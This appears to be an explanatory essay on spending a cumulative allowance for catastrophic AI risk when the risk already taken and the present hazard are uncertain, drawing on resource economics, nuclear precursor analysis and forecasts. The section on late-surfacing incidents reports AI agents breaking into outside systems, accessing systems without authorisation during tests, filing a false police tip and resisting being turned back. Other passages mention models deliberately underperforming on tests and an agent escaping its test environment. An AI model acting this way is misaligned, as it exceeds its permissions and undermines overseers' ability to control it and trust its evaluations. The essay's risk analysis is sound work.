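# Spending a Catastrophic AI Risk Allowance When Its Remaining Size Is Uncertain

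## A cumulative allowance for catastrophic AI risk and its three unknowns

A cumulative risk allowance is a limit on the total chance of catastrophe from artificial intelligence that a decision-maker will accept over a stated period, such as thirty years. The decision-maker may be a society, a regulator or a single developer. Catastrophe means disaster on the largest scale, such as an engineered pandemic or a permanent loss of human control over AI systems. Training a stronger model uses some of the allowance, and so does each month of running existing models. The balance is the allowance minus the risk already taken. Spending is the rate at which AI development and use reduce the balance.

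Earlier work on AI has also used risk budgets. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) treats a developer's risk tolerance as a "budget" that the developer may "spend" on new capabilities, with a larger share going, for instance, to coding ability and the cyberattacks it could enable. *CENTRY* (2026) divides a budget among the datasets, hardware and models of one AI system, and the system's estimated risk must stay within that budget at every instant. A cumulative allowance instead limits the running total of risk, which a quiet year does not reduce.

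Economists have long studied how fast to use up a fixed stock, such as an oil field, including when nobody knows its size. Applying their results to AI risk requires measuring the risk in units that can be added together.

### How hazard adds up to a probability

Hazard is the chance of catastrophe per month, or per unit of activity, given that none has happened yet. The economist Li Gan gives a small example. As Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, works it out, a hazard of 0.01 a month for a year adds up to a cumulative hazard of 0.12, and the probability of catastrophe within the year is about 11%. The probability is a little below 12% because the danger in December matters only if the world has come through the eleven months before it. For any cumulative hazard H,

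probability of catastrophe = 1 − e^(−H).

The formula comes from multiplying survival chances. If we divide the period into many short steps, the chance of surviving each one is 1 minus a tiny hazard, and the product of these chances approaches e^(−H) as the steps shrink. When H is small, it nearly equals the probability of catastrophe (H = 0.05 gives 4.9%). The gap widens as H grows, and a probability of 75% corresponds to a cumulative hazard of ln 4, about 1.39.

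The allowance is easier to track in cumulative hazard than in probability because hazards can be added directly. One point is 0.01 of cumulative hazard, which is roughly one percentage point of probability as long as the total is small. An allowance of 10 points corresponds to a 9.5% chance of catastrophe. Someone who would tolerate a probability P of catastrophe has an allowance of −ln(1 − P) in hazard, so a tolerance of 40% gives 51 points.

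Gan, following the philosopher Nick Bostrom, divides the risk that an allowance has to cover into state hazard and step hazard. State hazard builds up for as long as people use systems of a given capability. Step hazard comes with each advance to a stronger system, however quickly the developer makes it.

### Why anyone would keep a running total

Suppose a regulator approves any model that adds no more than 1 point of risk, and twenty models that each add 1 point are approved one after another. Together they add 20 points, which is an 18% chance of catastrophe, though no one ever decided that 18% was acceptable.

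A ceiling on monthly risk has the same gap. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, proposes such a ceiling in *How to pace the US frontier*, for example less than 1% existential risk per company per month. A company that stays just under that ceiling for 30 months accumulates about 30 points, or a total risk of 26%. Three such companies together accumulate about 90 points, or 59%. Gan models a ceiling of about this size together with a deadline for each stage of development. These rules set no limit on the total probability of catastrophe, which Gan reports as 8% under one policy and 75% at full speed.

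The monthly figure is based on a total, though. In the AI Futures Project's example, assessors put the chance of irreversible AI takeover at 75% if companies go at full speed from AI that fully automates coding to AI that dominates top human experts, a period of about a year and a half. They judge that regulation could lower this to around 40% while the United States stays ahead of China. Spread over three companies, the project says, that is roughly 1% per company per month. The arithmetic holds up, since 40% is 51 points and three companies using one point a month each would use that up in 17 months. The proposal comes close to an allowance, but it would enforce only the monthly limit and has no rule for what happens once the 51 points are used up.

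A limit on total risk, as seen from the start, works only if past risk counts toward it. If a society has an allowance of 5 points, uses all of it each year, and resets the account after every year it survives, it will run 100 points of hazard in twenty years, a 63% chance of catastrophe. A serious objection is that if the catastrophe has not happened, last year's risk hurt nobody, so a sensible planner would ignore it and weigh each new risk against its own benefits. But an allowance is a commitment made in advance, and it binds only someone who thinks the commitment worth keeping. If the benefits of AI turn out much larger than expected, there may be a good case for openly raising the allowance, which is different from forgetting how much has been used.

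### What frameworks and laws set instead

Surveys of company frameworks and of the main laws report no ceiling on catastrophic risk summed over models and years. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, compared twelve company policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and listed nine common elements, none of which is a cumulative limit. The central element, present in nine of the twelve policies, is the capability threshold. This is a level of dangerous ability, such as giving real help to someone building a biological weapon, at which the developer must add safeguards. METR also observed that there was no consensus on what counts as an "acceptable level" of risk.

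Thresholds of this kind apply to each model separately. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks a few categories of capability and requires safeguards for a model that reaches a given level in one of them. The procedure does not make the tenth such model harder to release than the first. The details may change, since OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the document (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026).

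Anthropic has moved further towards judging risk as a whole. Until early 2026, it was committed to reducing the absolute risk from its own models to acceptable levels, whatever other developers did. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective from July, replaces that commitment with company plans, separate recommendations for the whole industry, and a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report must assess the overall level of risk and explain whether the benefits justify it. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that the reports will cover marginal risk as well as overall risk. Each report could be read as a statement of the danger at one date. The policy does not require a running total across reports, and its main text sets no cumulative ceiling.

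Marginal risk is the extra danger a model adds compared with some baseline, such as competitors' models. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least six of thirteen published frameworks refer, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models. A company might therefore weaken its safeguards because a rival has released a similar model with weaker ones. The paper remarks that an airline could hardly persuade a regulator to relax its safety measures because a competitor had killed more people. It also warns that companies may accept a series of small increases in risk that accumulate. Once a rival's model is released, its danger becomes part of the baseline and the next company no longer counts it, even though it has already used up part of society's allowance.

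Most frameworks do not define a tolerable level of risk even for a single model. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve of them on 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. All twelve scored below 25% on defining risk tolerance, often because they rely on words like "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable definitions. The paper argues that a company without an explicit figure still sets a tolerance implicitly, through the safeguards it happens to choose, and that an explicit figure lets outsiders see when the standard slips. Both reasons would also apply to a cumulative figure.

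The laws mostly concern disclosure and single events. As Stelling and colleagues summarise them, the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act requires its signatories to supply a framework that meets certain criteria, and California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish one, with fines of up to $1 million for violating it. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) reports that SB-53 and New York's RAISE Act both define catastrophic risk by a contribution to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage, and that SB-53 counts property damage from a single incident. In Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026), the computer scientist Stephen Casper says he and his co-authors used the same thresholds to define a major AI-enabled terrorist attack. A draft federal bill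 that Anthropic has been showing to lawmakers uses them too. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Writes Its Own Rules for Shutting Down AI*, the draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of harm above those levels, so a risk of $900 million in damage would not qualify. All of these thresholds set how large a single event must be to count, but none limits how likely such an event may become over ten years of releases.

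Anterola and colleagues propose translating thresholds for misuse into expected annual harm. They calculate this as the number of attempts, times the chance that an attempt succeeds, times the harm when it does, minus the harm that would have happened without AI. These annual amounts could be summed over years, but they are in money or another unit of harm, not in probability of catastrophe. For biological weapons, the team found the evidence too thin to support a number.

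### The three unknowns

How much more AI activity can a society afford under a fixed allowance? The answer depends on three quantities: A, the total allowance; X, the risk already taken; and h, the hazard per unit of activity. Measure A and X in points and h in points per unit of activity, such as one company operating its most advanced systems for one month. The remaining activity is then

S = (A − X)/h.

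The allowance A is a choice, so no measurement can settle it, and people differ about it by many orders of magnitude. The AI Futures Project points out that American aviation rules cap the chance of a catastrophic failure at one in a billion per flight-hour, and calls its own 1% a month "enormously high" by comparison. It arrived at that figure by asking what regulation could achieve without losing the lead to China, rather than what people would tolerate. People also disagree about who should choose the allowance. Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025), in *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*, object that companies have largely set the thresholds so far, and want government, academia and civil society to have a say in what is "safe enough".

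The other two quantities are facts about the world, but nobody knows them well. The absence of a catastrophe so far is weak evidence about X, since a world that had already run 20 points of risk would still have had an 82% chance of avoiding one. The value of h changes with every new model and every improvement in safeguards, and Gan notes that nobody has measured how much hazard a month of safety research removes.

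Suppose, for illustration, that the allowance is 8 points and AI has already used 3 of them (X = 3), leaving a balance of 5. If h is 1 point per company-month, the rate in the AI Futures Project's proposal, the balance covers five company-months of activity, which three companies would use up in under two months. If h is 0.05, it covers a hundred company-months. If X is really 6, the balance falls to 2 and the remaining activity drops by 60%, whatever h is. If X is 9, the balance is already below zero, and any further activity adds to the overdraft, the risk taken beyond the allowance. Because the balance is the allowance minus X, an error of a point or two in X matters more as the balance shrinks.

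### Spending a balance of known size

When the decision-maker knows the balance exactly, economists often call the decision the cake-eating problem. Someone has a cake, will get no more, and must decide how much to eat each year.

Two numbers drive the answer. The discount rate d is the yearly rate at which later benefits count for less, either because people are impatient or because something unrelated may bring the whole programme to an end. Relative risk aversion, r, measures how fast the value of an extra unit of benefit falls as benefits grow. The usual way to write this is a utility function, a formula for how much a given level of spending c is worth:

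u(c) = c^(1−r)/(1 − r).

With r = 0.5 this is twice the square root of c, so quadrupling the spending only doubles the benefit. Gan also uses a square root for the value customers get from computing power. The cake-eating problem has no uncertainty, so r describes only how much people mind having a lot in some years and little in others.

The planner wants the largest possible sum of discounted utility without spending more than the balance B. Under the best plan it is impossible to gain by moving a little spending from one year to another. An extra unit at time t is worth e^(−dt) × c(t)^(−r) from today's point of view, and this must come out the same at every date. Solving for c(t) gives spending that declines at the steady rate d/r:

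c(t) = c(0) × e^(−(d/r)t).

Total spending along this path is c(0) divided by d/r. Setting that total equal to the balance B gives the starting rate, c(0) = (d/r) × B. Spending then falls at the rate d/r a year, so at every date it equals d/r times the remaining balance.

With a balance of 5 points, a discount rate of 5% and r = 0.5, d/r is 10%, so spending starts at 0.5 points a year and falls 10% a year. It falls that fast because, when r = 0.5, cutting spending by 10% raises the value of the next unit by about 5%, which offsets a year's discounting. After seven years, about half the balance is left and spending is down to 0.25 points a year. The balance never reaches zero. Someone with r = 2, who minds unevenness more, would start at 0.125 points a year and make the balance last much longer.

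This solution assumes an unlimited future. If the allowance covers a fixed period and leftover points have no value at the end, spending starts somewhat higher, at 0.53 points a year for a thirty-year period and 0.79 for a ten-year period. All these starting rates are far below the rates in the pacing proposals. One company running at 1 point a month would use 12 points a year, 24 times the starting rate in the unlimited-future example.

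Economists developed these models for oil, savings and the textbook cake-eating problem. Their application to the risk of AI catastrophe is untested, and some of the assumptions it requires look doubtful. The benchmark assumes that the remaining allowance stays the same while nobody spends it, that a point of risk yields the same benefit in any year, and that someone can hold spending to the plan. It also assumes that a figure such as 5 points is meaningful, which critics doubt. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* (p(doom) is shorthand for the probability that AI ends in disaster) calls for closer scrutiny of the assumptions and mathematics behind precise-looking estimates of catastrophic risk. If the critics are right, the models deserve more trust on whether uncertainty calls for faster or slower spending than on any particular figure in points.

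The decision-maker in the benchmark also knows that the remaining balance is 5 points, which no real decision-maker would know. If 5 points is only an average and the true balance may be 1 or 9, is 0.5 points a year still the right starting rate? If it is too fast, by how much?

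## How well the risk already taken and the present hazard can be known

A planner who knew that the balance lay between 1 and 9 points would be well informed for this subject. Evidence about the risk already taken (X) and the present hazard (h) comes from the absence of a catastrophe so far, near misses, forecasters, and developers' ratings of their own models.

### What a clear record can show

Suppose that powerful AI systems have been in use for 36 months without a catastrophe, and that the chance of one was the same number p in every month. The chance of n clear months in a row is (1 − p)^n, which becomes very small when p is large. Statisticians customarily reject any value of p that would have made the observed record less than 5% likely. The largest value they keep is the solution of

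(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is very nearly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and so

p ≈ 3/n.

This result is the rule of three, which medical researchers use to estimate how common a side effect could be when no patient in a trial has had it. With n = 36 the rule gives 8.3%, and the exact solution is 8.0%. Three clear years are therefore consistent with a hazard as high as about 8 points a month, eight times the monthly ceiling that the AI Futures Project proposed for a single company. Lowering the bound to 1 point a month would take 300 clear months, or 25 years, and lowering it to 0.05 points would take 500 years.

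The rule also assumes a constant hazard, which is hard to believe when developers release stronger models every few months. If only the three months since the latest release count, the exact bound is 63% a month. Counting company-months does not help much. Three companies over one year also make 36 company-months, but this calculation treats the companies as equally dangerous and ignores the new models they released during the year.

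A clear record is even weaker evidence about X, the risk already taken. The largest monthly hazard that passes the test is about 3/n, which adds up over n months to a cumulative hazard of 3, or 300 points. A longer record lowers the monthly bound but adds months in which hazard could build up, and the two effects cancel. A world that had already taken 300 points of risk would have had a 5% chance of avoiding catastrophe. So at the usual standard of proof, a clear record of any length cannot show that X is below 300 points, whereas the allowances in the worked examples are 5 to 10 points.

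A bound of this kind leaves out whatever else people know. Bayesian statisticians instead start from a prior, a spread of beliefs held before seeing the record, and adjust it. Suppose someone's prior for the monthly hazard is an exponential distribution (many small values, a few large ones) with an average of 1 point. This prior is equivalent to 100 months of observation, so 36 clear months lower the average from 1/100 to 1/136, or 0.74 points. For someone whose prior has an average of 0.05 points, the same record lowers it only to 0.049. The two estimates still differ by a factor of 15.

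### Whether survivors can trust their record

The record may also mislead because only survivors can read it. In *Anthropic Shadow*, Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue that past frequencies understate the danger of events that could have ended humanity. Their simplest model concerns one enormous volcanic eruption. In their example, the eruption has a 0.5 chance of happening in a million years of human evolution, and humanity has a 0.1 chance of surviving it if it happens.

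Imagine 1,000 planets with these odds. On 500 of them nothing happens. The other 500 suffer the eruption, and people survive on 50. That leaves 550 planets with historians, and only 50 of these, about 9%, have an eruption in their past. The true probability of 50% is 5.5 times what the survivors see. In general the ratio is

(1 − P + PQ)/Q,

which grows without limit as Q approaches zero. The three authors conclude that nobody should trust probabilities based on history for events that would certainly have wiped out humanity. Their own examples are mainly natural ones, such as asteroid impacts, whose rate people estimate partly from craters on Earth.

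Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, disputes this. He imagines a planet on which each generation faces a chance P of an eruption, and life comes through each eruption with a known chance Q. Jack lives in generation n, finds k eruptions in the geological record, and wants to estimate P. The probability of exactly that history, k eruptions and no fatal one, is proportional to

P^k × (1 − P)^(n−k) × Q^k.

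Q^k doesn't depend on P, so it doesn't affect the estimate of P. The rest of the likelihood peaks at the observed frequency, P = k/n, just as it would for a coin that landed heads k times in n flips. Thomas accepts the part of the older argument that says the record tends to understate P among planets that have survived n generations. But surviving that long is also evidence that P is low, and the two effects cancel.

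The main question is whether being alive counts as evidence about the danger. Thomas compares it with fishing. If Sarah's net has six-inch holes and she catches only large fish, she has learned little about small ones. But if someone who knew the pond designed the net to catch every fish in it, the size of the holes is evidence that there are no small fish. On Thomas's reading, Ćirković and his co-authors treat human survival like the first case, as no evidence about the danger.

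The argument is easier to settle for AI than for asteroids, because the people reading the record were alive before the hazard began. Thomas contrasts a study that seeks out healthy centenarians with one that picks its subjects when they are young and follows them, and the AI case looks more like the second. If so, the three years without a catastrophe can be taken at face value. Someone who sides with Ćirković and colleagues would give the record no weight as evidence about catastrophes that leave no survivors, but nearly full weight for an engineered pandemic that most people would survive. The choice makes little difference in practice, because even at face value the record is consistent with a risk as high as 8 points a month.

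### Near misses as fractions of an accident

Engineers learn more from years without accidents by asking how close each mishap came to causing one. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American nuclear power plants, has the most developed method. The method grew out of both a review committee's 1978 advice to make more use of operating data and the inquiry into the Three Mile Island accident, according to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024). A precursor is an event that leaves a plant closer to core damage, in which the reactor's fuel overheats and is destroyed.

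The analysis starts from the event reports that plant operators must submit. A contractor reads them all, about 100 to 200 a year recently, and screens out roughly 85%. For the rest, analysts use a computer model of the particular plant, which contains the sequences of failures that could lead to core damage and a probability for each failure. They change the model to match what happened, for example by marking a generator as failed, and run it again. They also estimate whether the crew could have repaired the fault in time.

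If the event was a disturbance such as an emergency shutdown or a loss of outside power, the result is a conditional core damage probability, the chance that such a disturbance, with the equipment in that state, would have damaged the core. If equipment was out of order while the plant ran normally, the result is the rise in core damage probability over the time the fault lasted. When both apply, analysts use the higher figure. On the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* page, a faulty condition counts as a precursor if the rise is at least one in a million, as important if it is at least one in ten thousand, and as significant if it is at least one in a thousand.

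A one-in-a-thousand chance of core damage is 0.1 points. The worst case since the mid-1990s scored 0.6 points. It involved several faults that inspectors and engineers found at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in 2002. Seven significant precursors occurred between June 1985 and February 2002, and their probabilities add up to about 3 points. None of them led to core damage, so a count of accidents would have scored all seven at zero. The NRC also keeps an index of the average risk per plant from all of a year's precursors, which is something like a running account.

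Even this account is imprecise. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025) records that operators filed 165 event reports in 2024, analysts examined 24 of the events, and ten precursors were identified, one of which did not come from an event report. Two of the 74 precursors over ten years carried about 65% of the total risk, so missing either one would have distorted the decade's total far more than missing dozens of the others. The 2024 report also settled two cases from the year before. The NRC first listed a generator failure at the Sequoyah plant under a preliminary inspection finding, then withdrew the finding because it could not blame the operator, but later calculated that the failure was a precursor at both reactors.

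To do the same for AI, a regulator would need reports of mishaps, a model of how a mishap leads to catastrophe, and a clear definition of the end state. Reporting is the easiest part to copy. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) examined nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries and drew lessons for the United States on near misses, mandatory reporting thresholds and voluntary reporting channels.

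The model is much harder to build. Nuclear analysts have decades of data on how often pumps, valves and generators fail, and a separate model for each plant. Suppose that an AI agent has escaped its test environment and three barriers remain before a catastrophe. If each barrier fails one time in ten, the escape used up 0.1 percentage points of the allowance. If each fails one time in three, it used up 3.7 points, and if each fails one time in a hundred, 0.0001 points. Regulators have no failure data from which to judge which of these rates is closest. The calculations also assume that the barriers fail independently, but a capable system that gets past one may well be better than average at getting past the next. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes a notable lack of stable scientific consensus in the field, which it attributes to the pace of technical change.

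For now, the AI version would yield a ranking of mishaps and a very wide range for each, not a single number. If mishaps ranked steadily worse over time, that would still be some evidence about whether h is rising.

### Incidents that surfaced late

A precursor count works only if somebody knows that the events happened. In 2026, AI developers and outside researchers repeatedly discovered or disclosed events weeks or months afterward.

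In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI published its technical report on the breach on 26 August. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reported that the company had missed and failed to act on several warnings in the weeks before the breach. An estimate of X at the end of June would have left these weeks out.

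At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during tests. On 9 September it disclosed a fourth, according to KSL's *Anthropic discloses fourth AI hacking incident missed in earlier review*. Muncaster (2026) reported the same case a day later in *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident*. Although Anthropic had searched its records specifically for such events, its earlier review had missed this one.

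Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) shows how long incidents can take to become public. On 28 September the research lab Transluce reported that AI agents had tried and failed to get into a Canadian government website on 28 May and 9 June, about four months earlier. Transluce could not confidently link the attempts to OpenAI, though it found them consistent with activity it had recently attributed to the company's agents. On 9 October Anthropic disclosed that one of its models had submitted a false tip to a police website on 18 July, twelve weeks earlier. On 23 October it disclosed an incident that had happened in the summer during tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models. A review of the incident found that the model had been very hard to turn back once it had started.

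As far as anyone has reported, none of these events came close to killing large numbers of people. The police website marked the tip as spam and nobody forwarded it, and the Canadian government found no sign of compromised systems. Each event may have used up a ten-thousandth of a point. But they do show that the list of mishaps for any recent quarter is incomplete when the quarter ends, so the count at that point is too low.

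If a regulator expects next quarter's disclosures to raise its estimate of X, the present estimate is too low and the regulator should raise it now. Insurers routinely make this kind of adjustment when they set money aside for accidents that have happened but have not yet been reported. Suppose that half of all incidents stay hidden for more than three months. A regulator who knows of six incidents from the quarter that ended three months ago should then estimate about twelve. The fraction is a guess, however, because nobody can count the incidents that are still hidden, and those that are never found are missing from the statistics on delay.

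### Forecasts and how far they spread

Forecasters have estimated the total risk, which cannot be worked out from the clear record or the list of incidents. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which specialists and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) gave probabilities and argued over them. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2023) reports the results. The median superforecaster gave about a 2% chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, and the median AI specialist gave 12%. For human extinction through AI, the medians were 0.38% and 3%. The two groups' estimates moved little closer despite months of discussion and prizes for good arguments.

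Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. The median probability they gave for extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power was 5%, and the average was about 15% because a minority gave very high figures. The median rose to 10% when the question named loss of control over AI as the cause, although adding that condition should make the outcome less likely. Different people answered the two versions, but the inconsistency still suggests that respondents may not hold these estimates firmly.

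Both surveys are several years old, and they asked about total future risk under whatever policies the respondents had in mind, not about X or today's h. Spread evenly over the 78 years to 2100, the superforecasters' 2% comes to about 0.002 points a month and the specialists' 12% to about 0.014. The AI Futures Project's 40% chance of AI takeover under good regulation works out at 3 points a month, more than a thousand times the superforecasters' rate. The comparison is unfair because the events differ and hardly anyone thinks the danger is spread evenly. But a planner looking for the hazard in a particular month will find respectable people at both ends of this range.

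The superforecasters earned their record mostly on questions that resolved within a year or two, such as elections and prices, where they could learn from mistakes. No one has a record of forecasting catastrophes that happen once, so theirs is a weaker reason to trust their estimates of catastrophic risk.

### What developers' ratings mean

Developers know their systems best, but they mostly rate the danger in words. Anthropic's *Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) judged that one Claude model posed a "very low, but not completely negligible" risk of harmful autonomous action that would contribute to a later catastrophe. OpenAI's levels, such as "High" and "Critical", describe what a model can do, so a model can stay at the same level while the chance of disaster rises or falls with its safeguards.

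Similar verbal ratings can mean very different probabilities. At the NRC, "very low" safety significance means a probability below one in a million, while the UN's climate panel uses "very unlikely" for anything up to 10%. If twenty models each carry a "very low" risk in the nuclear sense, together they add at most 0.002 percentage points. If the phrase means half a percentage point, they add 10 points, which would use up a typical allowance in the worked examples.

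Developers may have private estimates of the risk, but their published frameworks have not required them. In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer reviewed five developers' policies as they stood in early 2025 and found that none provided for estimating probabilities. They write for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and think that building superintelligent AI would most likely end in disaster, so they have reason to read the documents harshly. Their finding fits with a broader review by Stelling and colleagues, which gave twelve companies a median score of 17% for risk analysis and evaluation. Even a company that adopted the best practice found anywhere in the group would have scored only 28%. Most of the twelve scored near zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks.

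Collman and his co-authors want developers to publish figures even when the figures are guesses, and to revise them as knowledge improves. Tracking a cumulative allowance requires estimates that can be added together, which verbal ratings cannot be, though critics of precise-looking estimates will object. A regulator who receives ten reports with a risk rating of "very low" cannot tell whether the total is still very low.

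Better test results would narrow the range, up to a point. A capability test sets only a lower bound on a model's abilities, because the same model might do more with more time, better tools or further training. Collman and colleagues object that several frameworks treat this lower bound as an upper bound. They add that a capable model may deliberately do badly on a test, and that none of the five companies allowed adequately for false negatives, which are dangerous abilities that the tests miss. If tests miss a fifth of such abilities, a clean result justifies a much smaller reduction in the estimated hazard than it seems to, and the developer cannot learn the true fraction from tests that share the weakness. Stelling and co-authors recommend a safety margin in the thresholds for much the same reason.

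### Why the errors do not average out

Errors in independent estimates tend to cancel when the estimates are added. Suppose that a regulator adds up the ratings of twenty similarly dangerous models, and that each rating is typically off by 50% in either direction. The total is then off by only about 11%, because its relative error shrinks with the square root of the number of ratings. But if the same flaw causes all twenty errors, the total is off by the full 50%, and so is the rating of the twenty-first model, which determines h.

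The incidents of 2026 include such a flaw. Irregular, a cybersecurity testing company, was behind tests in which AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta compromised real computer systems. Martin (2026), in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*, reports that a spokesperson called the three cases "the exact same evaluation-environment issue" and would not say whether other clients had had it. Three developers that appeared to be gathering evidence separately had relied on one contractor. While the flaw lasted, tests meant to measure danger were adding to it at several companies at once, and nobody had counted the added danger in either the past total or the current rate.

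Even nuclear regulators have made errors that skew many risk estimates in the same direction. Until 2018, the NRC's precursor analyses generally omitted earthquakes when assessing faulty equipment, because not all the plant models covered them. This made every plant with an earthquake risk look slightly safer than it was, every year. The analyses generally did not include high winds until 2020, and most of the models still omit fires and floods inside the plant, which analysts now assess separately.

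The effect on the remaining activity is easy to work out. Write k for the factor by which the true risk exceeds the estimate, the same for past and present. The estimated remaining activity is (A − X)/h, and the true figure is

(A − kX)/(kh) = A/(kh) − X/h.

The last term, X/h, is the amount of activity so far, measured at the present hazard. It does not contain k, so an error common to both risk estimates leaves it unchanged. With an allowance of 8 points, an estimated X of 3 and an estimated h of 0.5 points per company-month, the remaining allowance seems to cover ten company-months. If both estimates are half the true values (k = 2), it covers only two. Correcting only X would give four, and correcting only h would give five. If both estimates are twice the true values, 26 company-months remain. If k is above about 2.7, the allowance has already been exceeded. Shared error also changes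 the best rate of spending, because a small remaining allowance then tends to coincide with a high hazard.

### A defensible range

A justifiable range for X, the risk already taken, extends a factor of ten in each direction from the best guess, and probably no less. The surveys' medians differ by a factor of six to eight between superforecasters and specialists, and individual answers differ by far more. Late disclosures and flaws shared across tests add further uncertainty. The absence of a catastrophe so far does little to narrow the range. A narrower range is no easier to justify for h, the present hazard, because developers' figures for it rest on the same tests.

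A best guess of 3 points for X then means a range of 0.3 to 30. If the estimate is lognormal (so that, for example, a tenth of the guess and ten times the guess are equally likely) and 95% of the probability lies in that range, the average of X is about 6 points, twice the best guess. With an allowance of 8 points, the remaining balance is 5 points using the best guess and 2 using the average, and there is a one-in-five chance that nothing is left.

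## The optimal use of a stock of unknown size

If the true balance is 1 point, the plan that starts at 0.5 points a year would use it up in a little over two years. If the balance is 9 points, the plan would never use the last four.

Kemp (1976) posed the general problem in a book chapter, *How to Eat a Cake of Unknown Size*. He found that the best rate of use, which falls steadily when the size is known, need not do so when it is unknown. Loury (1978), in *The Optimal Exploitation of an Unknown Reserve*, identified the one kind of belief about the size that makes a constant rate best, and Gilbert (1979) reached a similar result. Kumar (2005), in a paper with the same title as Kemp's chapter, derived most of the earlier results from a single condition, so his solution is the easiest to follow. Kemp and Long (2007), looking back on the problem in *Extracting Several Resource Deposits of Unknown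 Size*, wrote that someone who does not know how much there is "must proceed with caution", and that the right amount of caution changes as extraction goes on.

### A balance of 1 or 9 points

A small case from Kemp and Long closely resembles the choice between 1 and 9. An owner has a deposit that may have one layer or two. The owner knows the size of the first layer but learns whether the second exists only after using up the first.

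Suppose the balance is equally likely to be 1 or 9 points, so the planner has one sure point and an even chance of 8 more. With r = 0.5, the value of a known balance, used optimally, is proportional to its square root. An even chance of 8 points is therefore worth half of √8, or √2, which makes its certainty equivalent 2 points. Kemp and Long show that the owner should use the first layer as if the second were certain to hold this smaller amount. The planner therefore acts as though the balance were 3 points and starts by spending 10% of that, or 0.3 points a year instead of 0.5.

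The first point lasts about four years, during which spending falls to 0.2 points a year. Spending then stops if nothing is left, or immediately jumps to 0.8 points a year if 8 points are left.

### How an unknown size becomes an unknown end date

Kumar lets the balance take any value. Planned spending at date t is c(t), and Q(t) is the total spent by then if the stock lasts that long. The stock runs out before date t exactly when its size is below Q(t). So for a given spending path, the planner's beliefs about the size of the stock determine their beliefs about when it will run out. If there is a one-in-three chance that the balance is below 2 points, and the plan spends 2 points in eight years, there is a one-in-three chance that the programme ends within eight years. If the plan spent twice as fast, there would be the same chance that the programme ends within four years.

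In his lecture notes *Resource Extraction under Uncertainty*, the economist Jon Vislie (2016) pictures the total spent as water rising in a tank. The planner's choices determine when the water reaches each height.

The planner receives the benefit of date t only if the stock is still there. Let L(Q) be the chance that the balance is larger than Q. The expected benefit at date t is then u(c(t)) × L(Q(t)), and the planner wants the largest possible value of

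∫ e^(−dt) × u(c(t)) × L(Q(t)) dt.

This expression no longer contains anything random, so the planner can solve it with the same methods as the known-size problem. It has the same form as the problem Menahem Yaari analysed in 1965, which Loury cites, of a consumer who does not know how long they will live. But here every point spent today lowers L at all later dates, whereas Yaari's consumer cannot change the date of death by spending more.

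The exhaustion rate describes how quickly L falls. It is the chance that the next unit exhausts the stock, given that the stock has lasted so far:

g(Q) = −L′(Q)/L(Q).

Suppose there are 100 equally likely balances for the stock, of which 80 are larger than 1 point, and 8 of those 80 are no larger than 1.5 points. A planner who has spent 1 point without running out has a 10% chance of running out within the next half point, so the exhaustion rate is about 0.2 per point. If the planner spends 0.25 points a year, the chance of running out is about 5% a year.

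### What a saved unit buys

A unit saved today can be spent later, and when the planner doesn't know the stock's size, saving it may also make the programme last longer. Loury based his explanation on this possibility, and Vislie's notes work through it term by term.

Suppose a planner with r = 0.5, whose utility is 2√c, spends 0.25 points a year, which gives a utility of 2 × √0.25 = 1 per year. Marginal utility at this rate is 1/√0.25 = 2, so holding back 0.01 points reduces utility by 0.02. If the stock then runs out, the saved 0.01 points keep the programme going at the usual rate for another 0.04 years, or about two weeks. This adds 0.04 to utility, twice what the planner gave up.

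The saving pays so well because utility has diminishing returns. The last small cut in this year's spending removes the least valuable part of it, but an extra fortnight at the end brings a whole fortnight's benefit, including the most valuable part. In general the net gain, as a fraction of the sacrifice, is

[u(c)/c − u′(c)]/u′(c) = r/(1 − r),

which is 100% when r = 0.5.

The planner earns this return only if the stock happens to run out just then, which has a chance of g × c per year. The expected return from waiting is therefore g × c × r/(1 − r) a year. It has to make up for two losses. Later benefits count for less, at the rate d. If spending is growing, a later unit is also worth less because the planner already has more, and this loss is r times the growth rate. On the best path the planner cannot gain by shifting a little spending either way, so

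g(Q) × c × r/(1 − r) = d + r × (growth rate of c).

Rearranging gives the condition that Kumar uses throughout, here for the utility function of the examples:

growth rate of c = g(Q) × c/(1 − r) − d/r.

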